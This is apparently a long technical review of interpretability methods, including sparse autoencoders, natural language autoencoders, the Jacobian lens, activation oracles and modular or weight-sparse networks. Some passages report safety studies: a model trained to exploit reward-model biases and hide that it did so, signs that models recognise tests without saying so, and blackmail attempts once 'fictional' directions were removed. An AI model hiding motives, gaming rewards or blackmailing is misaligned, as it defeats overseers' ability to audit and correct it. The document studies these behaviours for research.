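Every autoencoder leaves some reconstruction error, so the company's table needs a row for it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance in hidden states at one layer. For Gemma 2 9B, researchers fitted a curve to the error as dictionaries grew, and the curve levelled off at 18.6% of the variance. This figure extrapolates beyond the dictionary sizes they tested, so it may not be a hard limit.

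These percentages can be a poor guide to how well the table explains any one service. Suppose a hidden state has 1,000 independent numbers with equal variance, and the dictionary reconstructs all but one. It explains 99.9% of the variance, but if the abuse classifier's head depends only on the missing number, the features explain none of the classifier's output. The company should therefore calculate the contribution of the error, $w_t\cdot e$, separately for every linear head. For the translator, it should compare translations made from $h$ and from $\hat h$.

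Experiments on behaviour confirm that the reconstruction error can matter. When Minder and colleagues compared base and chat models, adding all the crosscoder's features closed 59% of the gap in predictions over full responses. Adding instead the part of the chat model's hidden state that the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct closed slightly more. The features did much better than this error only at the start of a response.

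A large contribution to variance does not imply a large effect on behaviour either. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes work in which Gurnee and colleagues isolated a part of each concept's vector that accounted for 6–7% of its variance. When they swapped this part for another concept's, the other concept entered the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest of the vector.

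An autoencoder can reconstruct a hidden state perfectly and still get the features wrong. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two features that point in opposite directions along one dimension. If their true strengths are 1.0 and 0.8, the hidden state is 0.2. The autoencoder assigns 0.2 to the first feature and zero to the second, which reproduces the hidden state exactly.

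They also use the triangle from the earlier discussion of superposition, with three feature directions 120 degrees apart. For strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the autoencoder returns 0.3, 0 and 0. Part of that error is unavoidable, because strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 would produce the same hidden state. But a decoder limited to at most two active features would return 0.4 and 0.2, while the autoencoder misses the second feature.

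Cui and colleagues prove that, for a simplified autoencoder, an optimal solution has this defect whenever the shared directions form opposing pairs or regular polygons. Recovery becomes exact only as the features become so rare that almost no input contains more than one. A shared encoder is far from meeting that condition, since one message can activate features for all three services. The simplified autoencoder has no sparsity penalty and uses the same weights for the encoder and the directions, so practical autoencoders may do better or worse.

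### Features or probes?

If the company already knows which property it wants to detect, a probe is usually the better tool. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports a comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues (2025). They tested conditions in which sparse features might have an advantage, such as few examples, incorrect labels, or test data unlike the training data. Classifiers built on sparse features did better than ordinary logistic regression on some datasets but worse on average in every condition. Combining them with standard classifiers did not reliably help.

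The gap is also clear in a chess-playing model, where researchers know exactly which properties of the board the model should represent. Dictionary features scored 0.48 for coverage of these properties, while probes on the same hidden states scored 0.98.

Wu and colleagues (2025) found that sparse features had a similar disadvantage when used to control a model's output. They scored each method from 0 to 2 for introducing a concept while keeping the text fluent and relevant. Sparse features scored 0.165, compared with 0.239 for a direction calculated from labelled examples and 0.894 for asking for the concept in a prompt.

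Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replied that much of the problem came from choosing the wrong features. When they used labelled examples to choose and label the sparse features, steering with them came close to the benchmark's result for low-rank fine-tuning, though prompting was still better. This result makes the features look more useful but removes part of their appeal, because the company would still need labelled examples of the property.

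These comparisons all begin with a property that someone has already named. A dictionary is attractive mainly because it can suggest properties nobody thought to test, as the crosscoder did with pro-China narratives. The company could therefore use sparse features to find candidate properties, then collect examples and train a probe for each one that mattered. Nobody has measured how many important properties this search would miss in an encoder like the company's.

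### Can one feature change without disturbing others?

Finding a feature does not guarantee that the company can change it in isolation. In the first example, the two directions have a dot product of 0.6, so raising the second feature by 1 also raises the reading along the first by 0.6. Miller and colleagues tried to reduce this interference by making the directions in a dictionary nearly perpendicular. They added a penalty to the autoencoder's training:

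$$\lambda\sum_{i<j}(d_i\cdot d_j)^2.$$

Under simplifying assumptions, they prove an upper bound on the average side effect of changing a feature, and this bound falls as these squared dot products get smaller. The dot products cannot all be zero, because the dictionary had 65,536 features and hidden states in the model, Gemma 2 2B, have only 2,304 dimensions. A standard bound on overlapping directions implies that the typical dot product between two features is at least about 0.02. That is small for one pair, but each feature can interfere with 65,535 others.

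The team inserted the autoencoder halfway through the model and passed only its reconstruction to later layers. This removes one of the problems with ordinary autoencoders, because no unexplained error can bypass the dictionary. The team then froze the autoencoder's directions and fine-tuned the rest of the model on mathematics problems.

To test the features, they found 12 that represented men's first names and swapped them in 30 word problems, making 3,960 combinations. With the strongest penalty, the new name appeared in 74.9% of the outputs, compared with 62.2% without the penalty. Accuracy on the problems did not change significantly.

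The penalty clearly made the swaps more effective, but the evidence that it made them disturb less of the output is weaker. The share of the original wording that survived a swap in the same order rose only from 76.3% without the penalty to 77.3% with the strongest one, and it fell to 74.6% and 73.0% with the two weaker penalties. A measure of changes in the other features also improved slightly with the strongest penalty and worsened with the weaker ones.

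The task was also relatively easy, as Miller and colleagues acknowledge, because changing a person's name should not affect the arithmetic. A harder test would change something that several parts of the answer depend on. Their comparison also doesn't show how much inserting the autoencoder degrades the model, because the model without the penalty contained one too.

Work outside language suggests that some concepts may be impossible to separate this way. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes an experiment by Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues on models that analyse recordings of brain activity. The researchers could change some clinical concepts selectively, but the patient's age and signs of disease were so closely linked that they could not suppress either one alone.

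Perpendicular features would not make the company's services independent either. Suppose the directions for threats and French are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the translator's head depends on both. Since the directions are perpendicular, removing the threat feature will leave the French feature unchanged. It will still change the translation, because the translator needs the threat feature to translate threats correctly. To avoid this, the company would have to remove the threat feature only from the vectors it sends to services that do not need it.

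## Can a hidden state be translated into words?

A language model can learn to turn a hidden state into a few paragraphs of English that usually get the general subject right but get many details wrong. The main method is the natural language autoencoder, which researchers at Anthropic published in May 2026. People can read its descriptions straight away, whereas someone has to label the features that a sparse autoencoder produces. Auditors have used such descriptions to trace a model's fault to the training data that caused it and, in a test, to uncover a motive that researchers had hidden in a model. However, training rewards a description for helping another model rebuild the hidden state, which a false description can also do.

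### From hidden state to text and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with the language model they want to interpret and make two more copies of it. One copy, the verbalizer, receives a hidden state $h$ in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description $z$ of up to about 500 tokens. The other, the reconstructor, reads only the description and returns a vector $\hat h(z)$. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the average of

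$$\lVert h - \hat h(z)\rVert^2,$$

while the original model stays fixed.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to predict the original hidden state from its description. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, because it affects the reconstruction error only through the words it samples. In the versions for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same hidden state, and training makes those with the smallest reconstruction errors more likely.

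An untrained copy writes nonsense when it receives a hidden state as if it were a word. The researchers therefore began by asking Claude Opus 4.5 to list what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of various text snippets. They trained the verbalizer to produce these lists from the hidden states, and the reconstructor to produce the hidden states from the lists. The descriptions begin as one model's guesses about another, and they keep that style as training continues. In some early runs without this step, the descriptions turned into garbled text even as reconstruction improved.

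The team reports the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for a reconstructor that always returns the average hidden state and 1 for a perfect one. Initial training typically reached 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8.

### Do better reconstructions mean better descriptions?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran five tests in which they could predict what information a hidden state should contain. Scores rose as reconstruction improved for all three Claude models, though some gains were small. On one set of classification questions, the score for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. A model that could read the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so the tests are better for comparing autoencoders than for showing that one reveals anything hidden.

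Editing a description gives stronger evidence. When Opus 4.6 had read the first line of a couplet ending in "grab it", the description of its hidden state already contained the coming rhyme, "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, rebuilt a vector from each version, and added the difference $\Delta$ to the hidden state:

$$h' = h + \alpha\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert},\qquad \Delta = \hat h(z_{\text{edited}}) - \hat h(z),$$

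where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. At sufficient strength, "rabbit" disappeared and the model usually rhymed with "mouse" or "house". The steering succeeded only about half the time, though, and some of the verses made little sense.

The edit may simply have made the word "mouse" more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt indicated that even numbers earned a reward, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number although the user had asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steering with the difference produced more odd answers than steering with a random vector. The edited word was not itself an answer, so this suggests that the description had captured something the model used.

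The company could try this on its encoder. It could change "threat" to "joke" in the description of a message, add the resulting difference to the shared vector, and see how each head's output changes.

### Use in audits

Anthropic used the method while auditing Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions contained references to the user's supposed native language long before the model switched, and often before the prompt gave any plausible clue. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples, and found some whose prompts had been translated into English while the answers remained in the original language.

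Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs that a model recognised tests without mentioning it. These signs appeared in 26% of problems from a popular coding benchmark and in 16% of tests for destructive actions while coding, but in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Making test prompts more realistic tended to lower the rate, as one would expect if the measure tracks something real.

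The percentages are useful mainly for comparison. A transcript counted as positive if any of 50 randomly chosen tokens had a description that referred to a test, so sampling more tokens would tend to raise the rate. In a test of whether the model would use blackmail, the descriptions showed awareness of being tested less often than the model's written reasoning did.

The auditing game tested whether an AI auditor could find the known common cause of a model's habits. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed biases in reward models, which score answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. The resulting habits included putting chocolate in recipes. With natural language autoencoders but no access to the training data, the auditor found the cause 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% when it had only other tools.

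The method helped, but the auditor still failed in at least 85% of attempts and did not find significantly more of the individual habits. The researchers had also extended an earlier grading rubric to credit evidence from a model's internals, which they thought the old rubric undervalued. They applied the new rubric to every condition, but the win rates depend partly on that change.

### When a false description scores well

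Researchers call the invented details confabulations. In their own analysis, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions were right more often about general themes than about specifics. A description of a text about Korean history might name a historical source that the text never mentioned. Deleting true claims damaged reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to tell whether any particular claim was true.

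They advise readers to look for themes, give more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens, and confirm important findings by other methods. Their evidence for the first two rules concerns claims about the input text, which anyone can check. The rules may not work as well for claims about the model's reasoning, which matter more to an auditor.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports outside tests of four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the assertions in the autoencoders' descriptions were unsupported or contradicted by the source text. These figures may somewhat overstate the confabulation, because a correct account of something the model being described had inferred could count as unsupported. Despite the errors, a model that read only the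 descriptions could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, and took this as a sign that reinforcement learning was probably not encouraging such claims. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, unsupported claims and writing defects both increased as reconstruction improved. The models and the scoring differed, so both findings may be correct.

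Part of the difficulty lies in what the reward can detect. If hidden states and reconstructions both have length one, the lowest average error for a given description is

$$2 - 2\lVert\mu(z)\rVert,$$

where $\mu(z)$ is the average of all the hidden states that would receive that description. Suppose there are four equally likely hidden states, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). A description that rules out the last two is informative, but the average of the remaining two is still zero, so the error stays at 2. Lek and colleagues propose a reward based on the whole range of hidden states that fit a description. It kept much of the gain in usefulness and limited the growth of confabulation.

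A description can also get a high reward despite false details. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, changed individual claims in descriptions from one of the released autoencoders and tested whether reconstruction got worse. Reconstruction got worse for only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims. This is a lower bound, because the test often missed information known to be present. Still, the score seems to depend mostly on the gist, so the company's autoencoder could describe a threat against the wrong person with almost no drop in its score.

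Dingeto found a worse problem in small artificial settings where he knew the true content exactly. In all five runs of standard training, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, meaning false statements that the reconstructor relied on to rebuild the hidden state. With a separately trained reconstructor, most of this reliance disappeared, but reliance on true claims remained. The translation models described earlier had the same problem, as their English drifted when training rewarded only their joint success.

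Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, which makes a code based on exact wording or order unlikely. But if "red" had come to mean blue, a French translation would preserve the error. Swapping in an independent reconstructor is a better check for that kind of code. Nobody has shown that the Claude autoencoders contain such a code.

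*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) distinguishes identifying a hidden state from describing it correctly. The true account of a hidden state ranked above accounts of other hidden states in all 320 comparisons. It ranked above fluent accounts of the same hidden state that contained one, two or four false claims only 56% to 64% of the time, where chance is 50%. A description might therefore show which message the encoder had processed but leave unclear, for example, whether Ana threatened Ben or Ben threatened Ana.

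*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) draws a similar distinction. It defines a faithful explanation as one that describes the role a hidden state actually plays in producing the output. An intervention tests this directly, but a good reconstruction does not. On this view, the experiment with rewards and penalties is better evidence than any reconstruction score, though it supports only the claim the researchers edited.

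### Tests with known answers, and possible remedies

The most favourable later results are in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026). Mossing also co-wrote the original paper. In the tests, Qwen3-8B had to guess a blog author's age group, the period in which a book was written, or the native language of an essay's author. For almost every wording of the questions, it did better from descriptions of its own hidden states than from the text itself. So the descriptions can bring out information that a model has but does not report. Claude Opus 4.8 was much better at these tasks when it simply read the text, so an autoencoder has less to reveal in a stronger model.

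The method was less promising for explaining why a model had acted as it did. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether a description could show that a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Scores rose early in training, but neither further training nor any of their improvements raised them further. They cite work by Karvonen and colleagues in which several techniques, including these autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

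Longer training could make the descriptions less useful. After the first fifth of training, they became worse at revealing a text's historical period or the method behind a mathematical answer, even though reconstruction kept improving. Information that matters to an auditor may do little to improve reconstruction. This could be a particular problem with the company's encoder, because a description of limited length might cover the information used for translation but omit the one direction that the abuse classifier uses.

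To reduce false claims, Bazzani and Mossing added a short final training phase in which another model rewarded accurate statements and penalised inaccurate ones. Accuracy improved substantially, and results on the other tests got little worse, except that sensitivity to concepts the researchers had injected fell. When they applied the reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. The reward neither credits nor penalises claims about the model's inner state, because the judging model cannot check them.

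Dingeto's remedy is to train the target model itself, adding simple heads that predict chosen properties from its hidden state. For the company, this would mean adding tasks to the shared encoder. In the small language model Pythia-160M, a separate probe then distinguished true from false claims about those properties with a score of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without the extra heads (0.5 is chance). The verbalizer still stated the chosen content correctly less than half the time. The probe was therefore more reliable than the verbalizer, but someone has to choose the properties in advance.

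### Words the model is ready to use

An alternative is to look only for concepts that the model could itself put into words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, find these with a method they call the Jacobian lens. They measure how a small change in a hidden state at layer $\ell$ would affect the final layer, at the same token and at later ones, and average the result over 1,000 prompts:

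$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right],\qquad t' \geq t.$$

Multiplying a hidden state by $J_\ell$ and then by the model's output weights gives a score for every word or word piece in the model's vocabulary. The highest-scoring words are those the hidden state tends to make the model produce, now or later. Averaging over many prompts separates this general tendency from what the model is about to write in one context.

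Each word piece has a direction in the representation. Gurnee and colleagues define the "J-space" as the set of vectors made by adding a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance in hidden states. The words corresponding to these directions make sense only from about a third of the way through the model until shortly before the output.

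Different tasks draw on the same representation. The researchers replaced the direction for "France" with the one for "China" and asked the model for the country's capital, language and continent. The answers changed to match China. Across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap produced the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, or in 101 when they doubled its strength. The swap worked best for countries and worst for numbers.

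The team tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the representation by using questions with an unstated intermediate step, such as "How many legs does the animal that spins webs have?" They found a direction for each intermediate concept without using the lens, and split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. They then replaced the concept with another, such as spider with ant, and counted how often the answer changed to match.

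| What the researchers swapped | Answer changed as expected |
|---|---|
| The word directions themselves | 60% |
| The part of the concept inside the J-space | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space part held fixed | 6% |

About 10–15% of the variance produced most of the effect, just as a small share did in the team's concept swaps described earlier. A natural language autoencoder that explains 80% of the variance could therefore in principle miss the J-space entirely.

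But many tasks hardly depend on the J-space. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "Spanish" for "French" while the model worked on a Spanish passage, it named French as the language and gave a French author, but continued the passage in Spanish. They also removed the ten strongest word directions at each token. The model still judged sentiment and grammatical acceptability almost as well as before, but its translation, summarising and multi-step reasoning fell below the level of a smaller model.

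If the company's services behave similarly, the lens would reveal more about the translator than about the classifier or the corrector. An abuse classifier could use a representation of threats that never appears among the words the lens produces. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a well-practised form of misbehaviour might also bypass the J-space. The lens can also miss concepts that take several word pieces to express.

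The J-space can still matter for safety. In 180 trials of the blackmail test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 often wrote that the scenario was artificial, and it never attempted blackmail. After the researchers removed directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 trials. The main experiments used Anthropic's models, but Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

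### Asking a hidden state a question

Activation oracles are models trained to answer questions about hidden states, such as whether a message contains a threat. An auditor can ask directly about a property that a general description might omit. But the question suggests an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rewording changed the scores by up to 10% in either direction, and the oracles produced confident but made-up explanations.

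*Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports that an oracle scored 0.55 at predicting which of two answers a model was about to give, barely better than chance (0.5). The oracle beat an ordinary language model at predicting neighbouring words from the same tokens, so it may have been using some information from the hidden states. On politically sensitive topics, however, its own model already contained the facts it was supposed to find, and it answered more readily when it received no hidden states. The company should also test its oracle without hidden states, because an oracle may appear to be reading the encoder when it is only producing what a threatening message usually contains.

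### Fine-tuned models and shared encoders

Some evidence suggests that a verbalizer keeps working after the model it describes is fine-tuned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw good transfer between versions of a model but did not study it carefully. Bazzani and Mossing trained their autoencoders on the original Qwen3-8B and applied them to 20 fine-tuned versions, each hiding a secret word. The descriptions could reveal the words, but for six of the words an earlier layer worked better than the one used in training. The choice of layer also mattered in the auditing game, where an autoencoder trained on a later layer revealed some of the model's habits but not the motive behind them.

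Larger updates could cause more trouble. In Dingeto's experiments, the accuracy of old probes fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of further training, but a linear map between old and new hidden states restored it. The company could try using such a map to convert an updated encoder's vectors before giving them to an old verbalizer, but it would have to recheck the descriptions.

None of these studies tested an encoder trained jointly on several services, with a separate head for each. The autoencoders were built from copies of the model they describe, so an encoder that cannot write text would need a separate language model as its verbalizer. A description of the shared vector would not show which parts each head uses, so the company would still need ablations to find out.

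These tools also do not yet provide a reliable transcript when models exchange KV caches, because the standard autoencoder reads only one layer at one token.

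## Can a network be built from parts that people can read?

Developers can make parts of a network easier to read by changing its architecture or training to give those parts clearer roles, rather than interpreting the network after ordinary training. Nobody has yet done this for the whole of a large shared encoder. Some designs lose little accuracy but reveal little more than which part of the network handles an input. Designs that reveal more either need far more computing power or rely on a list of concepts that someone has to choose, and those concepts can carry information beyond what their names describe.

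### What a router reveals

In a mixture of experts, several parallel sub-networks called experts replace the single feed-forward block in a layer. A router multiplies a token's hidden state $x$ by a matrix to get one score per expert, and converts the scores into weights $g_i(x)$ that add up to 1. Only the $k$ experts with the largest weights process the token. If $T$ is the set of chosen experts and $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$, the layer returns

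$$y = \sum_{i\in T} g_i(x)\,E_i(x).$$

Suppose four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. Their weights are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. If $k$ is 2, the layer adds 0.64 times the first expert's output to 0.24 times the second's and does not run the other two. Developers use this design to save computation. Training tends to send most tokens to a few experts, so developers usually add a penalty for uneven use.

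Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, argue that each expert has to handle several narrow topics, because text contains far more of them than a layer has experts. They propose that an expert's topics are mostly unrelated, rather than related like anatomy and diseases, and call this superposed specialisation. One of their examples is an expert that handles C/C++ preprocessor directives as well as herbs and spices. If they are right, the company is unlikely to get the convenient split of one expert for threats and another for spelling.

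They give two reasons to expect this. First, topics that rarely occur together can share an expert without interfering, just as rare features can share dimensions. Second, the penalty for uneven use may contribute, because if a training batch covers only a few subjects, the router has to spread each subject over many experts to use them all evenly. The second reason depends on small batches, but one of the two models they studied, OLMoE-1B-7B, was trained on batches of 4 million tokens, which would normally cover many subjects.

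To test the idea, Lasy and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose each expert. They then grouped the features' descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert's 20 features fell into 10.8 clusters on average in OLMoE-1B-7B and 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. Twenty features assigned at random would occupy about 16.6 clusters, so an expert's topics are more closely related than a random selection but still varied. The researchers also compare their results with the single cluster they would expect if each expert had one domain. This comparison is less informative because related topics such as anatomy and diseases could easily land in different clusters, which makes one cluster a severe standard.

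RouterInterp turns such features into a description of each expert. It first estimates which 45 features most influence whether the router chooses the expert. For each feature, it collects passages where the feature is active, including some in which the token goes to the expert and some in which it goes elsewhere. A language model reads both sets and writes one description. A second language model then uses the description to predict whether the router chose the expert in new passages, 15% of which are positive examples. The F1 score combines the share of positive examples that this model identifies with the share of its positive predictions that are correct.

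| Basis for predicting the router's choice | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE-1B-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Always predicting that the router chose the expert | 0.261 | 0.261 |
| The 100 tokens that most often go to the expert | 0.299 | 0.342 |
| A description based on passages where the expert's output is largest | 0.383 | 0.305 |
| A RouterInterp description | 0.492 | 0.602 |

The descriptions are clearly better than lists of tokens, but they are far from complete. In one version of the test on gpt-oss-20b, they identified 64% of the positive examples on average, and only 47% of the positive predictions were correct. An auditor who used them to work out which messages an expert had processed would often be wrong.

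Knowing that an expert matters for some behaviour is different from knowing its role. Lasy and colleagues cite work by Fayyaz and colleagues in which disabling a small set of experts reliably switched a model's safety refusals on or off. Those experts may also have had many other uses. If the company disabled an expert that often handled threats, the model might also get worse at translating recipes.

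### Are experts more readable than dense layers?

Individual neurons inside experts seem easier to interpret than those in dense layers, which use all their neurons for every token. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, compared the two in 12 models, using 58 concepts from grammar, code, LaTeX and ordinary text. They fitted probes to detect each concept, varying the number of neurons a probe could use from 1 to 64. If a single neuron is enough to detect a concept, the network has not spread the concept over many neurons.

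Probes on experts often scored close to their maximum with one neuron, while probes on dense layers usually needed more. The experts' advantage was larger in models that use a smaller share of their experts for each token. OLMoE-1B-7B did better than a dense model from the same family that uses seven times as many weights per token, so model size alone does not explain the advantage.

However, the comparison favours experts. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues reported the best result from any expert in any layer, and OLMoE-1B-7B has 1,024 experts, while a dense model has only one block per layer. They also tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it, so the router had already partly sorted the tokens. A neuron that detects French among those tokens might not detect it among others.

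Herbst and colleagues also disagree with RouterInterp about what experts do. They conclude that experts perform narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, and most of their descriptions of experts scored above 0.8. But half the examples in their test were positive, so always answering yes would score 0.67. Lasy and colleagues tried the same method of describing experts on their own, harder test, and the third row of the table shows the results. The two groups may also be measuring different things. Herbst and colleagues described each expert from the passages where it has the largest effect on the residual stream, while RouterInterp examines when the router chooses the expert. An expert could be chosen for many topics but have a large effect on only one.

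Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, looked for specialisation in neurons instead of whole experts. For each kind of text, such as medicine or code, they selected the 6.25% of neurons that contributed most to their layer's output, taking the router's weights into account. Two samples of the same kind shared 58–74% of these neurons, compared with 15–24% for samples of different kinds and about 6% by chance.

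The neurons for each subject were spread unevenly over experts that also served other subjects. For a typical subject, 13–23% of experts held 66–83% of the neurons selected for that subject alone. The router also tended to send text on the subject to these experts. An expert can therefore be used disproportionately for medical text while also serving other subjects, which explains why researchers looking at whole experts have disagreed.

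Multiple-choice questions and ordinary text of a similar kind shared only about 35% of their top neurons, so a list of neurons for "medicine" depends partly on how the prompt is written. During a model's initial training, the ranking of neurons kept changing after the ranking of experts looked stable, so an expert's label could seem up to date when the neurons responsible for it had changed. Later training, such as tuning the model for conversation, left the ranking of neurons almost unchanged.

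Routing separates computation much more than it separates information. Every expert adds its output to the residual stream, so later layers and all three of the company's heads can use that output, even if the expert is perfectly labelled.

### Separate weights for separate tasks

A network with no experts or router can also develop specialised parts if training penalises it for using many weights. In *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained a network with three hidden layers of 300 units on five rules at once. Given two seven-bit binary numbers, $a$ and $b$, the network had to produce $a+b$, $ab$, $a^2$, $b^2$ and $a(a+b)$ in separate blocks of outputs. The training loss included a penalty proportional to the absolute size of the weights, which pushes weights that do little towards zero.

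To measure specialisation, the researchers estimated how much removing each weight would change the output for each rule, relative to the usual size of that output. A weight counted as important for a rule only if it was in the top quarter of its weight matrix for that rule. They then calculated the share $p_r$ of the weight's total importance that belonged to each rule $r$, and gave the weight the score

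$$z = \frac{\sum_r p_r^2 - \tfrac15}{1-\tfrac15}.$$

A weight that matters for only one rule scores 1. One that matters equally for two rules scores $(0.5-0.2)/0.8 = 0.375$, and one that matters equally for all five scores 0. The specialisation score for a block is the average $z$ of its weights, with more important weights counting more.

The median score in the deepest hidden block was 0.277 over 30 training runs with no penalty, and 0.883 at a penalty strength of 5. Doubling that strength brought no further improvement. The second block reached intermediate scores, while the first stayed weakly specialised, and many of its weights served several rules. A penalty on squared weights, which shrinks weights but removes few of them, produced much less specialisation in the deeper blocks.

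Shi and colleagues suggest that early layers compute features that several rules need, and that later layers make the rules easier to separate. The separate output blocks probably help too. If the penalty leaves a neuron in the last hidden layer connected to only one rule's outputs, the weights into that neuron can affect only that rule. The sparse heads discussed earlier aligned features with neurons in a similar way.

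The score somewhat overstates how separate the rules are, because a weight just inside the top quarter for one rule and just outside it for another counts as fully specialised. The researchers therefore also ran the network with only the weights selected for one rule, setting the others to zero. It largely retained its accuracy on that rule and lost accuracy on the others. This shows that the selected weights are enough for their own rule, but it doesn't show whether the network could do the other tasks without them, so it falls short of a double dissociation.

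The researchers also tested whether the parts could be reused. They used the weights selected for addition to compute $a+b$, rounded the result to binary digits, and passed it with $a$ to the weights selected for multiplication. With no further training, the combination computed $a(a+b)$. At penalty strengths of 5 and 10, it was at least as accurate as the original network on that rule. The value passed between the two parts was a binary number that a person could check, which is the kind of interface that Drexler's picture of separate services calls for.

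This experiment is far from a test on a language encoder, because the rules were simple, the researchers chose them in advance, and each had its own outputs. A small transformer trained on the same five rules also yielded parts that preserved their own rule better than the others, but that task was easier in the same ways. The accuracy figures also do not show how much the penalty lowers accuracy, because they compare each part with the penalised network it came from.

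### Modules that compete for inputs

With a penalty on weights, researchers have to find the specialised parts after training. In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) instead divide a layer into modules at the start and let training determine what each one does. For each image, the module whose neurons respond most strongly stays active and the others are set to zero, so no separate router is needed.

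If $q(x)$ gives the probability of choosing each module for input $x$, calculated from the strength of the responses, the training loss is

$$L_{\text{task}} + \alpha\Big(\text{average of } H(q(x)) - H(\bar q)\Big),$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread, $\bar q$ is the average of $q(x)$ over a batch of images, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the added terms. The first entropy term rewards a confident choice for each image. The second rewards even use of the modules across the batch, and without it one module could take over. Neither term uses the image's label.

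A small network with one layer divided into four modules classified images from 100 categories with 57.84% accuracy, compared with 58.77% for an ordinary network. The mutual information between the chosen module and the category, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, was 0.649, out of a maximum of about 1.39 for four modules. It was 0.036 when the ordinary layer was divided into similar blocks. Categories from the same broad group, such as dogs or vehicles, shared a module about three times as often as expected by chance.

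A different method, which discourages connections between blocks of neurons, reached only 0.049. Separating parts of a network in this way therefore did not give them recognisable roles.

The ablation results are less impressive. Removing a module from the second of three hidden layers lowered performance by 22.4 percentage points on the categories that mostly used it and by 11.4 on the others, a gap of 11.0 points. The gap in an ordinary network was almost as large, at 10.6 points. The method made a clearer difference in the third layer, where the gap was 18.2 points, compared with 6.8 in an ordinary network. Even there, performance on categories that mostly used other modules fell by 9.2 points, so the company could not expect to remove such a module without affecting other services.

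Accuracy also depends on which layer is divided into modules. In a single run for each layer, dividing the first reduced accuracy by 1.6 points, while dividing the third increased it slightly. Rossigneux and Haroun conclude that features in the first layer are still too general to split up. Their results, like those of Shi and colleagues, suggest that a multi-task encoder will be easier to divide near its heads than near its input.

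### Networks made mostly of zeros

Weight-sparse transformers come closest to letting people follow a whole computation. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code and forced nearly all the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron therefore had only a few connections, which made the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

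For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task when they fixed everything outside it at its average activity. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted text equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance.

One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit had 9 connections and 12 nodes, each a neuron or a single channel through which numbers pass. One neuron detected any opening quotation mark, and another distinguished single from double. An attention head then used the first signal to find the mark and copied the second signal to the end of the string.

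The researchers tested their understanding of another circuit by using it to predict a mistake. The model determines whether to close one bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. A very long list should therefore dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. Long lists did cause this mistake, both in this model and in dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence than a plausible label because the researchers correctly predicted the model's behavior on inputs they had not used to find the circuit.

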